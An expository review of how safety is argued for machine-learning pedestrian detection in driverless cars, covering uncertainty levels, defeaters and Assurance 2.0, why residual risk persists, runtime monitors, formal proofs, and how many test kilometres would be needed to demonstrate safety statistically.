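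But if the team took all its pictures on dry nights, taking ten times as many would narrow the range without reducing the uncertainty about the miss rate in rain. This is a level 3 problem. Subjective probabilities may still help here, since an engineer who has worked with other cameras might estimate that rain doubles the miss rate. At level 4, even such an estimate has little basis. The team may blame darkness when the real cause is a coat fabric that reflects almost none of the headlamps' light. It can rank the explanations it has thought of by plausibility, but it has no good grounds for assigning them probabilities.

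Dow explains why some doubts cannot be measured as probabilities. For a probability to be measurable, she writes, "the range of possible outcomes must be known with certainty", and so must the structure that generates them. An engineer could assign a probability to the assumption in question, such as a 90% chance that wet nights are like dry ones, but that figure rests on further assumptions, which would need probabilities too. Burton and Herd call this regress the "uncertainty escalator", a term they take from Jon Williamson.

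The other scale, from Bradley and Drechsler (2014), measures how much information a person has for making a judgement. Certainty means full knowledge of the system. Mild uncertainty allows a precise judgement, such as a well-founded probability, while severe uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise one. Ignorance means there is too little information for any judgement. The two scales can be used together. At level 2, for example, a wide confidence interval indicates more severe uncertainty than a narrow one.

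Burton and Herd define a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions carry only mild uncertainty at each of the four levels. A precise miss rate therefore cannot make up for ignorance about what causes the misses. The definition is useful as a checklist, but applying it takes judgement, and they offer no evidence that two assessors would grade the same argument alike. Level 2 also corresponds only loosely to statistics, because Dow means a degree of belief, whereas a confidence interval describes how often a method would capture the true value over repeated sampling.

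### The argument for a machine-learning function

Burton and Herd apply these scales to an argument for a function built with supervised learning. Its main claim is that the function fulfils its safety contract often enough for a stated task, environment and car. A separate argument covers programming mistakes and hardware faults. The main claim rests on claims about the function's specification, data, design, evaluation and operation.

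Developers have to show that the specification describes the possible inputs well enough and that the requirements derived from it are complete. They also have to define the function's limits clearly enough for the designers of the rest of the car to compensate for them. For example, if those designers know that a pedestrian detector misses people beyond 60 metres at night, they can limit the car's speed.

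Developers have to argue that the images and labels suit the place where the system will be used, that they include conditions likely to reveal weaknesses, and that the test set is independent of the training set. Public datasets have an advantage because many researchers have examined them, but a team that uses one still has to make this argument.

The design claim is that the chosen kind of network can do the task, that training has reduced its weaknesses, and that other parts of the system catch enough of the remaining errors. For example, a plausibility check can reject a pedestrian who seems to have moved 20 metres between two frames. The claim also depends on the computer in the car. To fit a network onto a smaller chip, engineers may remove some of its connections or use less precise arithmetic, so the network in the car differs slightly from the one they tested.

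Evaluation includes tests against the requirements and tests of individual properties, such as robustness. Formal verification can sometimes prove mathematically that no change below a certain size to a given image will alter the network's output, which removes the sampling uncertainty for those changes. But Burton and Herd note that the choice of image depends on assumptions about the input space, so doubt remains at levels 3 and 4.

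Once the car is in service, developers must detect changes in its surroundings and have procedures for recording problems, restricting or halting the system, and updating it safely. An update that improves one property must not make another unacceptably worse. For example, retraining on more night images might weaken the detector in low sun. If the evidence never reaches the required level, developers may have to renegotiate the requirements, for instance by adding radar and accepting a weaker camera system.

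### Pedestrian recognition, assertion by assertion

Burton and Herd then examine five assertions in an argument for a deep neural network that recognises pedestrians.

| Claim | Assertion in doubt | Reason for doubt | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input space is well defined. | Solution | Nobody fully understands what constitutes a pedestrian. | Detect all obstacles, restrict the environment, keep collecting observations |
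| The derived requirements are complete. | Inference | The chosen properties may not reflect the weaknesses that matter. | Analyse failures systematically, using test results |
| Safeguards catch the remaining errors. | Context | Developers cannot define an unfamiliar input, and the network is opaque. | As for the input space |
| Safeguards catch the remaining errors. | Solution | Unfamiliar inputs are rare and poorly defined, so tests of the safeguard are hard to interpret. | Dedicated tests, including artificial images |
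| Safeguards catch the remaining errors. | Inference | Unfamiliar inputs may cause few of the failures. | Experiments on how often they occur and whether they cause errors |

The deepest problem is defining a pedestrian. *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning* (Chechik, 2019) uses this as an example of a concept that is hard to specify. To show that it has defined its input space, a team can use evidence such as a standard vocabulary for street scenes, a list of known triggering conditions and observations from the road. But the vocabulary is only qualitative, and it may have no category for a person in an inflatable dinosaur costume. Burton and Herd therefore rate the uncertainty as potentially severe, and possibly as level 4 (ignorance).

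One proposed remedy is to require the network to detect every obstacle, human or not. It then no longer matters whether a costume makes a person hard to recognise, but the car loses the distinction between a person at the kerb, who may step into the road, and a litter bin. Some of the difficulty therefore moves from recognising people to predicting what objects will do.

Even with a perfect definition, engineers would still have to turn "identify pedestrians" into requirements they can measure. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. This becomes a requirement that no box the network draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that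 would contain the whole person.

A network that draws no boxes meets this requirement. The guidance presents the requirement as a single example, and a real specification would also limit missed detections. But a network might meet that limit too and still miss the same person for several frames in a row. Burton and Herd place this doubt at level 3, since it concerns whether the chosen properties are complete and valid. They recommend analysing failures found in testing, identifying their causes and adding requirements to address them.

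Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data, so that the car can slow down or rely on another sensor. It is meant to protect against whatever the specification missed, but Burton and Herd find that weaknesses in the context, the evidence and the inference undermine confidence in it.

The safety argument's context includes the assumption that unfamiliar inputs will occur, so it must also define familiar ones. Suppose the training images include people with umbrellas in light rain and people without umbrellas in heavy rain. Whether a person with an umbrella in heavy rain counts as unfamiliar depends on whether the definition covers objects, weather or combinations of the two. Choosing a definition is harder because engineers cannot easily see which differences affect the network's output.

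As evidence, the developers might show the software 1,000 pictures of snowstorms and find that it flags 950. This result is precise, but a detection rate supports the safety argument only if the snowstorms are representative of the unfamiliar things the car will meet. Examples of such things are rare and hard to collect. Artificial images can fill some of the gaps, but only with scenes that somebody has thought of.

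Doubt can enter a safety argument at the inference that flagging unfamiliar inputs will make the car fail less often. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 100 people, 90 of them in ordinary scenes. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch only the other ten misses. Developers may not know the real split, because the cause of a neural network's error is hard to trace.

All of these doubts about the safeguard come from the same incomplete description of the input space. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit, much as an engineer would check whether one power cut could disable two backup systems. By that test, out-of-distribution detection offers less independent protection than it appears to, because it depends on the description whose gaps it is supposed to cover.

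### The "4+1" principles

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) sets out the "4+1" principles for conventional safety-critical software. The first four are that developers should define requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards, preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down, show that the software satisfies them, and identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software. The "+1" is that confidence that these four principles have been met should be proportionate to the software's contribution to risk.

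AI-based autonomous systems do not yet reach the same integrity as conventional safety-critical systems. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) describe gaps that developers would have to close to get there. They look for the causes in the uncertainty of the assurance arguments and propose extensions to conventional methods. They suggest that combining these extensions in one framework may partly reduce the gaps.

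The pedestrian detector shows how hard the principles are to follow. Its developers cannot fully define what it should detect, and some of the intent is lost when they turn "identify pedestrians" into a requirement on the size of a bounding box. Tests on a sample of images can show only that the network probably satisfies a requirement, and it may respond to an unfamiliar scene in a hazardous way that nobody has identified. The "+1" principle is perhaps the hardest to follow, because it requires the most confidence where the detector contributes most to the risk, as in dense city traffic, and developers have the least confidence there.

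### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Developers who write a safety argument naturally look for evidence that supports it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists this confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with assurance after the fact and safety cases that are only paperwork. One countermeasure is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference.

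*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. Suppose a team claims, based on a test, that its detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians at night. A trial in which it misses 50 out of 1,000 is a rebutting defeater, because it is reason to believe the claim is false. If a reviewer finds that the test images were also in the training set, that is an undercutting defeater, because the test no longer supports the claim, even though the claim may still be true.

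In a dialectic argument, reviewers raise challenges and developers answer them by producing new evidence, changing the system or weakening the claim. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) points out that a traditional case relies on human judgement to check its evidence, assumptions and reasoning. Because that judgement is fallible, the paper calls for somebody to challenge it.

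Dialectic is central to Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A finished case has relevant and strong evidence and deductively valid reasoning, with inductive steps only where absolutely necessary. It also records the defeaters the developers have responded to. The aim is an indefeasible argument, roughly one that no known doubt can overturn. Bloomfield and Rushby have since added a way to calculate confidence, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) keeps indefeasibility and dialectic as the primary criteria.

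The idea of indefeasibility comes from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief and a reason for it, but is right only by luck. She would withdraw the belief if she learned that the clock had stopped. In his slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby requires a justification so good that no new information would change the conclusion. His more realistic version requires only that we cannot imagine information that would change it. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020), he accepts that full knowledge would require omniscience and that people can achieve only well-justified belief.

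In an open context, these two versions differ. The team whose model of traffic predated electric scooters might have been unable to imagine anything that would change its conclusion, even though scooters would have changed it.

A deductive argument from tests still needs the premise that the sample represents the conditions of use, so doubt about the sample becomes doubt about that premise. Stating the premise explicitly makes it easier for reviewers to challenge.

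### Searching for what nobody has conceived

A reviewer who has never thought of scooters can still raise a doubt that covers them by writing, "At least one kind of road user is missing from the list." To refute this defeater, the developers would have to show that the list is complete. They can weaken it by reporting a year of driving in which the cars met nothing unlisted, but they cannot eliminate it, so it will remain unresolved in any honest safety case for an open context.

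Outsiders can make the doubt more specific. A wheelchair user or an engineer from a snowier city may immediately see something the team has overlooked. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for documenting defeaters, asks teams to write out their assumptions because a reviewer may not know them or find them intuitive. This gives reviewers more to question, but it helps less with an assumption so natural to the team that nobody thinks to write it down.

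Large language models can also generate challenges to a safety argument. They draw on what many people have written, so they may suggest doubts that are new to the team. Judging these suggestions is harder than generating them. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which two safety experts reviewed generated defeaters by hand and showed little agreement. The paper proposes an automatic classifier to assess them instead, and tests it on safety cases for adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider. A good classifier would save reviewers' time, but it would not identify doubts that the language model had failed to generate.

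A team might hope to use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many doubts both missed, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose team A finds 20 reasons to doubt a safety case, team B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Team B has found half of team A's doubts. If its 15 are also half of all the doubts, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

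This calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every doubt is equally likely to be found. A doubt that neither team can conceive of will not be found, so it is not among the 30. If the teams have similar training and blind spots, their lists will overlap more, which will lower the estimated total and make the search look more complete than it is.

Hazards that nobody thought of before release can still appear in operation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable general-purpose AI models, adds a category of "contextual doubt" for external factors that developers do not control, and suggests monitoring the safety case during operation as one way to manage it. For a driverless car, this could mean recording every unexplained hard brake, which requires no theory of the cause. Burton and Herd likewise expect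 developers to have only qualitative arguments for the absence of unknown unknowns before release, and indirect numerical evidence, such as accident rates, afterwards. Because that later evidence comes from cars already on the road, the first sign of a hazard the developers missed may be an injury.

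## Why residual risk can be reduced but not eliminated

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte and colleagues argue that developers can never bring the risk of a driverless car down to zero, however good their safety case is. It is a position paper by researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig and engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN, Infineon and Deutsche Bahn, and it states the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, the steps are these:

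1. Risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, as ISO 31000 defines it.
2. Assurance uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a safety claim holds, and safety is an objective.
3. Assurance uncertainty therefore amounts to a residual risk.
4. Developers can never remove all uncertainty about an open world, because they cannot foresee every situation the car will meet.
5. They can therefore reduce the residual risk but never eliminate it.

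Step 4 is almost true by definition, since an open context is one that nobody can fully specify. But assessors need to check whether a particular set of streets is open in this sense.

Step 5 also needs the premise that the remaining uncertainty can affect somebody's safety. A car locked in a garage endangers no pedestrians, however unpredictable the city is. The premise holds for cars moving among pedestrians, so the argument works for the systems it is about. But it shows only that some risk remains, which could be one death in a trillion kilometres or one in a thousand. Nolte and colleagues therefore also require developers to prove that the remaining risk is acceptable to society.

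### A pedestrian between parked cars

In the paper's hypothetical example, a car is driving past a row of parked vehicles on a straight city street, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The example includes no risk figures. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, and the hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time. The designers never specified that parked vehicles create hidden areas where people may be standing. Under ISO 21448, that omission is a specification insufficiency, and a pedestrian in a hidden area is the triggering condition.

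To fix this, the designers add hidden areas to the car's model of its surroundings and require the car to respond to road users it cannot see. If the car uses machine learning for perception, its training set must then contain labelled hidden areas.

Suppose an autonomous car needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 7 metres from 30 km/h and 1.3 metres from 10 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 25 km/h. If she steps out 1 metre ahead, the limit is about 8 km/h. At any useful speed there is some distance within which the car cannot stop, so the developers have to decide how unlikely it must be that a pedestrian steps out within that distance.

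A car running only hand-written rules would be just as dangerous if its designers had forgotten the hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues therefore attribute much of the difficulty of assuring driverless cars to the open context and only part of it to AI. They cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman's slogan that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped process in which engineers check each level of a design against its requirements. In their view, the open context breaks it too. The difficulties they regard as specific to AI are the opacity of very large networks, their sensitivity to small changes in the input, and questions about datasets, such as whether the labels are right. They do not include the difficulty of defining the input space, because any system in an open context faces it.

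Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, had already separated the difficulty of the task from the properties of a particular learning technique, but they also describe how the first leads to the second. Sensors give a noisy, incomplete picture of a complicated street, engineers use machine learning to cope with it, and the learned software adds its own uncertainties. Going back to hand-written rules might well make the car's perception worse, so the comparison with a "classic" system is partly artificial. Neither paper measures how much risk comes from each source. The pedestrian case shows that the open context can create a dangerous gap without any AI, which is good evidence that it causes "some" of the problem but weaker evidence that it causes "much" of it.

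### Risk and doubt about risk

Step 3 is the questionable step because it treats doubt about a car as a danger from the car. Under the narrower definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, doubt alone is not a risk, since a lack of test evidence does not itself injure anyone. An excellent detector that its developers have barely tested poses little risk, even though there is much doubt about it. Conversely, a team may know from years of records that its car's brakes fail once in 10,000 uses. That car is dangerous, but the team has little doubt about how dangerous it is.

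Risk and doubt can even move in opposite directions. A software update that corrects a weakness makes the car safer, but it also increases doubt because the old test results become less relevant. Another year of testing with no change to the car reduces the doubt but not the risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, separates chance from doubts about the evidence in an example based on statistical testing, which some nuclear applications use. Random tests support a claim about how often a system fails on demand. One branch of the argument deals with chance, since even a poor system may pass a series of tests by luck. The other deals with doubts such as whether the tests really ran in succession with no other failures. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers sometimes have to model both together, because they can depend on each other.

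The restatement holds under ISO 31000, which defines risk broadly enough to include a doubtful safety case, as a threat to the objective of having a safe car. But Nolte and colleagues then ask whether the residual risk is "unreasonable", a term from ISO 26262, where risk means probable harm. Under that definition, more documentation reduces risk only if it leads somebody to change the car or how people use it. A reader who misses the change of definition may conclude that documentation alone makes a car less likely to hit someone.

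### Adding the doubt to the estimate

Combining uncertainty and risk into a single figure makes more sense for someone who must decide now whether to release a car, because she cannot wait to learn which risk estimate is right.

In this invented example, a team is 99% confident that its car will have one serious crash in 100 million kilometres. It gives a 1% probability to the possibility that its safety argument is badly wrong and the true rate is one in 100,000 kilometres. The expected rate per kilometre is each rate multiplied by its probability:

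$$0.99 \times 10^{-8} + 0.01 \times 10^{-5} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

This is about 1.1 crashes in 10 million kilometres, or eleven times the rate the team believes in. About 91% of it comes from the 1% doubt. That affects where the team should put its effort:

| | Expected crashes per 100 million km |
|---|---|
| **Original estimate** | 11.0 |
| **Car ten times safer, if the safety argument is right** | 10.1 |
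| **Doubt halved, from 1% to 0.5%** | 6.0 |

Improving an already good car tenfold barely changes the result, while halving the doubt cuts it by 45%. This assumes that the improvement doesn't help in the bad case. A measure that also helped in that case, such as driving more slowly everywhere, would reduce the result much more.

The reasoning resembles an argument about physics experiments that might, in theory, cause a catastrophe. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that a risk assessment can give only the probability of a hazard assuming that its main argument is correct. If the calculated probability is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter far more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the Large Hadron Collider and concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk depends mostly on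 the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

Critics object that such reasoning would count against even harmless acts, since nobody can completely rule out a disaster from dropping a pencil. Ord and his co-authors maintain that their correction makes a large difference even to someone who is 90% confident that the published estimates should be taken at face value. For the invented car, giving 90% weight to the team's own figure and 10% to the corrected one yields an expected rate of 2 crashes per 100 million kilometres, twice what the team believes.

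No car in the example has the expected rate. Over 10 million kilometres, a fleet would have about 0.1 serious crashes if the team is right and about 100 if it is wrong. Unlike the physicists, the team could also find out fairly easily which is true, because a car with the worse rate would have about ten serious crashes in a trial of a million kilometres. But the trial can settle the question only if it includes the conditions that make the argument wrong. If the car fails in snow, a summer trial without crashes would not reveal the problem.

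### Where the probabilities come from

The calculation requires a probability for the bad case and a crash rate for it. When the team knows what might be wrong, as with the untested snow, it can at least estimate both, using the district's snowfall and failure rates from similar cameras. Under ontological uncertainty, as with the electric scooters that nobody had foreseen, the team cannot estimate either number.

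The team could still assign a 1% probability to "something we have not thought of", but the expected crash rate would then depend mostly on that figure. If the crash rate with such a flaw is one per 100,000 kilometres, a 0.1% probability of the flaw gives an expected 2 crashes per 100 million kilometres, and a 10% probability gives about 101. The team has no evidence for choosing between these probabilities, and the crash rate with the flaw is also a guess. On Dow's account, the probability of such an unnamed flaw is not measurable.

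A safety authority could count how many earlier safety cases turned out to have serious gaps and use that proportion as a starting point for judging a new one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* mentions a comparable finding from science, that one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flawed statistical results. Such a count is a good reason not to give one's own argument a 99.99% chance of being right. However, it can't be used to work out how often a car with an unknown flaw will crash, and a new kind of car may have few relevant predecessors.

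An expected rate is therefore reasonable for doubts that the team can name and roughly measure. For other doubts, it is more honest to report the estimated rate and list the reasons to distrust it separately than to combine the rate with an invented percentage.

### Why some risk persists

Several things keep the risk above zero, and more money helps with some of them more than others.

| Reason | What reduces it | Kind of limit |
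|---|---|---|
| **Chance**, such as a pedestrian's sudden step | Better prediction, lower speed | Principle, for a car moving among people |
| **Finite samples** | More tests | Cost, for any target above zero |
| **Unconceived factors** | Outside reviewers, experience in use | Principle, since nobody can show the list is complete |
| **Residual model errors** | Better data, networks and safeguards | Mostly cost |
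| **Change over time** | Monitoring and updates | Principle for foresight, cost for catching up |

Finite samples and unconceived factors are the easiest to confuse. If the streets stay the same and the sample is random, each additional test narrows the uncertainty about the failure rate, and a team can reduce it to any target above zero by running enough tests. Testing does not reduce the uncertainty from unconceived factors in this predictable way, because developers may discover any particular factor but can never know that they have found them all. Burton and McDermid expect unknown triggering conditions to remain in any complex system of this kind, particularly those that involve an interaction between the environment and the system's own state. Such interactions are much harder to predict than a camera's weakness in poor light.

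Residual risk also comes from untested combinations of familiar conditions. Rueß and Burton discuss dividing the environment into cells according to *n* features, which gives 2ⁿ cells if each feature is either present or absent. With 20 features there are about a million combinations, and with 30 about a billion. Developers can describe every combination in advance, but none can afford to test them all.

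Burton and Herd believe that some errors will inevitably remain in a realistic machine-learning model. This is a judgement from engineering experience, and no theorem proves that a network must miss a clearly visible pedestrian. The limit is stricter when the image lacks the necessary information. If a van completely hides a child from every sensor, no network can detect her, and the car can only infer that somebody might be there.

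Even a thorough safety case becomes less reliable as conditions change. Burton and McDermid conclude that historical data are an unreliable guide to future risk when both the system and its surroundings keep changing. They want developers to make the system resilient to events nobody foresaw, as well as robust against foreseen ones. Driving slowly, for example, gives a car more time to stop and makes a collision less severe, whatever the unforeseen event is.

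### Restricting the environment or the task

Developers can make the context less open by narrowing the operational design domain, which can remove whole classes of hazard. For example, banning the car from streets with parking lanes would remove the hazard of pedestrians stepping out from between parked cars, although the developers would have to make sure that nobody parks illegally on the permitted streets. Pedestrians could still step out from behind hedges, buses and rubbish bins. If the operator fences the route and keeps everyone else out, much like a railway, the context is hardly open any more, and the argument that an open context makes residual risk unavoidable mostly no longer applies.

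Rueß and Burton describe how companies collect driving scenarios from large numbers of real and simulated vehicles, hoping to cover every situation and so build a "digital rail". The scenarios reduce ignorance about ordinary traffic, but collecting them is expensive, and Rueß and Burton see no clear way to tell when there are enough, because rare anomalies are so numerous. If engineers have overlooked something, a physical rail still keeps a train on its route, but a list of scenarios cannot do that for a car.

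Burton and Herd's other remedy is to simplify the task to avoiding every obstacle, which makes gaps in the definition of a pedestrian matter less. But somebody still has to define an obstacle. A hole does not rise above the road, and black ice looks like part of it. A car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag may be hit from behind. The simplification also does not help with a pedestrian whom the sensors cannot detect.

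### Stopping when unsure

A driverless car can slow down when it cannot determine what lies ahead, as a cautious driver would. Rueß and Burton describe an emergency braking system that gathers more sensor data before acting when another car's position is uncertain. They also describe a two-channel design in which the AI proposes an action and a monitor built with traditional methods checks whether that action is safe. If it is not, a simpler and more predictable controller takes over. This design can prevent many of the AI's errors from causing harm, and engineers can verify the monitor more thoroughly than the AI.

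The design depends on the car detecting that something is wrong. If a detector wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence, the monitor can catch the error only if it has another source of information. Burton and McDermid find the same difficulty in systems that adapt their behaviour to the current risk. The supervising part needs a model that can identify dangers the rest of the system misses, and its designers face the same semantic gap as the original designers. Redundant sensors can help if they do not fail together.

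Stopping to avoid one danger can create another, for example when a car halts on a level crossing, in the fast lane of a motorway or in front of an ambulance. For emergency braking there may not be time for any alternative, and Rueß and Burton note that handing control to a person does not help when the system has to act faster than people can.

### Proof under assumptions

Mathematical proof seems to offer more assurance than testing, because it covers every case that satisfies its assumptions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a formal model of driving that engineers can use to prove that certain behaviours, such as keeping a minimum distance from the car ahead, are safe.

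A simplified calculation shows how such a proof works. Two cars travel at the same speed *v*, and the one in front brakes as hard as it can, at *b*_front. The car behind reacts after a time *ρ* and brakes at *b*_rear or harder. If it brakes less sharply than the front car, it avoids a collision as long as the gap between them is larger than

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}$$

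The first two terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops. At 72 km/h (20 metres per second), with a reaction time of one second, a rear deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a front deceleration of 8, the minimum gap is 45 metres. This follows from the laws of motion, so establishing it requires no testing.

Now suppose the road is wetter than the engineers assumed and the rear car can decelerate at only 3 m/s². It needs a gap of about 62 metres. With a gap of 45 metres, it hits the stationary front car at 36 km/h, even though the theorem is correct, because the road no longer meets the theorem's assumptions.

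The proof also depends on the car measuring the gap correctly. Rueß and Burton derive a requirement on perception from the safety of the whole system. If *S* is the set of situations that count as safe, perception has to satisfy

$$\forall x \in S:\; \mathit{perception}(x) \in wp(\mathit{controller})(S)$$

Here *x* is the actual situation and *perception*(*x*) is the car's picture of it. The expression on the right, the controller's weakest precondition, is the set of all pictures from which the controller will keep the car within *S*. So in every safe situation, perception must give the controller a picture good enough to keep the car safe. An engineer may be able to prove that the controller does its part. For a neural network that handles perception, developers mostly have to rely on tests, so the original doubt remains.

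Researchers have tried to include some of this doubt in the proof. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, refers to an extension that accounts for uncertain perception. A car can then keep a larger distance when its measurements are poor, but it needs an estimate of how poor they are. Rueß and Burton wrote in 2022 that engineers still knew very little about how to construct sets of safe situations systematically, and that the sets would have to be revised continually as conditions changed. Formal proof is still valuable because it removes doubt about the reasoning and produces an explicit list of assumptions to check.

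### Causal world models

A world model is software that predicts the results of each action the car might take. If the model represents causes, the car may be able to handle situations missing from its training data, where a detector that only recognises familiar patterns is weak. If a ball rolls out between two parked cars, somebody was probably playing with it, so the model could predict that a child may follow, even if no training video shows such a scene. In the case of the hidden pedestrian, a world model can represent the space behind a van as possibly occupied, so that the car slows down.

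*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes that the world model pass its predictions, uncertainty and any unresolved premises to a separate safety filter, which can accept, change or reject an action. When current evidence does not support the premises, the system looks again, defers the action or refrains from it. The paper acknowledges that a hazard outside the range of possibilities the model represents "cannot be recovered by better calibration", that is, by making the model's stated probabilities match how often its predictions come true.

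In the scooter example, a model with no variable for scooters may give accurate probabilities for pedestrians and cyclists and still mispredict a scooter rider. A model that can revise its structure might add the missing category, but only after the car has encountered scooters and enough predictions have failed.

Accurate prediction is not enough to make a system safe. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) points out that errors can also enter through the observations, the model's memory, the evaluation of possible plans and the execution of the chosen plan. These errors can persist when the system learns from its own results. A car may correctly predict that a child will run into the road but then choose a bad manoeuvre, or choose the right one but brake too late.

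### When no convincing argument is possible

Nolte and colleagues ask whether the risk can ever be zero. Burton and Herd conclude that no one can show the risk is low enough when the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. Having to show this is a stricter test in practice, because even a very safe system may fail it.

That answer depends on current methods, whereas Nolte and colleagues' claim would hold however much methods improved. Burton and Herd also specify that the actual complexity of the environment, task and system matters, not the perceived complexity. A team may therefore build a persuasive argument on the mistaken belief that its case is easy, for example because it visited a suburban route past a school only during the holidays, when the route was quiet.

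The remedies above can move a system out of the hopeless category. A shuttle that follows one route at 15 km/h has a simpler environment than a taxi that serves a whole city. A verified monitor makes the behaviour of an opaque network easier to predict. Burton and Herd require a new assessment of the safety argument each time the operator loosens such a restriction, and observations that contradict the argument may force the operator to tighten the restriction again.

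## What statistical theory says about testing

The most direct evidence that a car is safe is that it has driven a long way without hurting anyone. Statisticians can calculate how far it must drive to show that it meets a given safety target. When the target is a death rate, the distance is usually more than developers can drive before releasing a car, so researchers have looked for ways to shorten it. Each method replaces some of the driving with an assumption, and these assumptions are hardest to justify for conditions nobody has seen.

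### How far a car must drive without a failure

Let *λ* be the probability that a car fails in any one kilometre, where a failure is whatever event the claim is about, such as a collision or a death. If kilometres are independent, the probability of driving *d* kilometres without a failure is

$$(1-\lambda)^d \approx e^{-\lambda d}$$

To support a claim at 95% confidence, the team drives far enough that a car at the target rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

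$$d = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For 95% confidence, the car must therefore drive about three times the average distance between failures that the target allows, without a failure. For a target of one collision per 3.85 million kilometres, this is about 11.6 million kilometres. At 99% confidence, the factor is 4.6. If the team plans a trial that allows one collision, the factor at 95% confidence is about 4.7, which gives about 18 million kilometres.

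The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the car meets the target. The test also often fails cars that do meet the target. A car exactly at the target rate has a 5% chance of passing, a car with half that rate has a 22% chance, and a car with a tenth of that rate will still have a collision, and so fail, about a quarter of the time.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. With 2,500 cars it would take six months, but a developer can hardly put that many on the road before knowing whether they are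 safe.

Stronger claims need much longer distances. All the figures in this table are in miles and at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no events in the trial** | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| **Rate known to within 20%** | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| **Rate 20% lower than for human drivers** | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

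The last row assumes that the cars really are 20% better and gives the trial an 80% chance of showing it. If they are only 5% better, the distance needed to show this for deaths rises to 215 billion miles.

Testing can estimate a crash rate much sooner than a death rate because crashes are more common. However, a low crash rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, since a car might avoid most minor collisions and still fail to see a pedestrian when travelling at speed. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known, although the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and many injuries and crashes go unreported. Their estimates of the required test distances are therefore optimistic.

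### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the probability of failure per kilometre is constant, that failures are independent, and that the car does not change during the trial. None of these assumptions is quite true of a car under development.

As with test images, trial conditions have to match those of later operation, so 11.6 million kilometres driven in dry weather support a claim only about dry weather.

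Developers also update their software, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 40 km/h cover about 2.9 million kilometres a month, so they would need four months to reach the collision target. If the team changes the software every month and restarts the trial each time, no version will complete it. A serious accident can have the same effect. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, note that a redesign after a death could make the data on that death obsolete.

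One defence of the constant rate is that the car's overall safety may depend mainly on a simple backup, such as an emergency stop, which stays the same while the learned software changes. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept this only as a first approximation. New driving software makes different mistakes, which the backup may be worse at catching.

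### The limit on ultra-high reliability

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that some systems need ultra-high reliability, a level so demanding that nobody could gain enough confidence in them from failure-free testing alone. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) traces the argument to civil aviation, where manufacturers could carry out only a small amount of test operation before commercial flights.

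If the target is one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the rule above requires a test of three billion hours, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously. The aircraft may well be that reliable, but a test could not show it in any practical amount of time.

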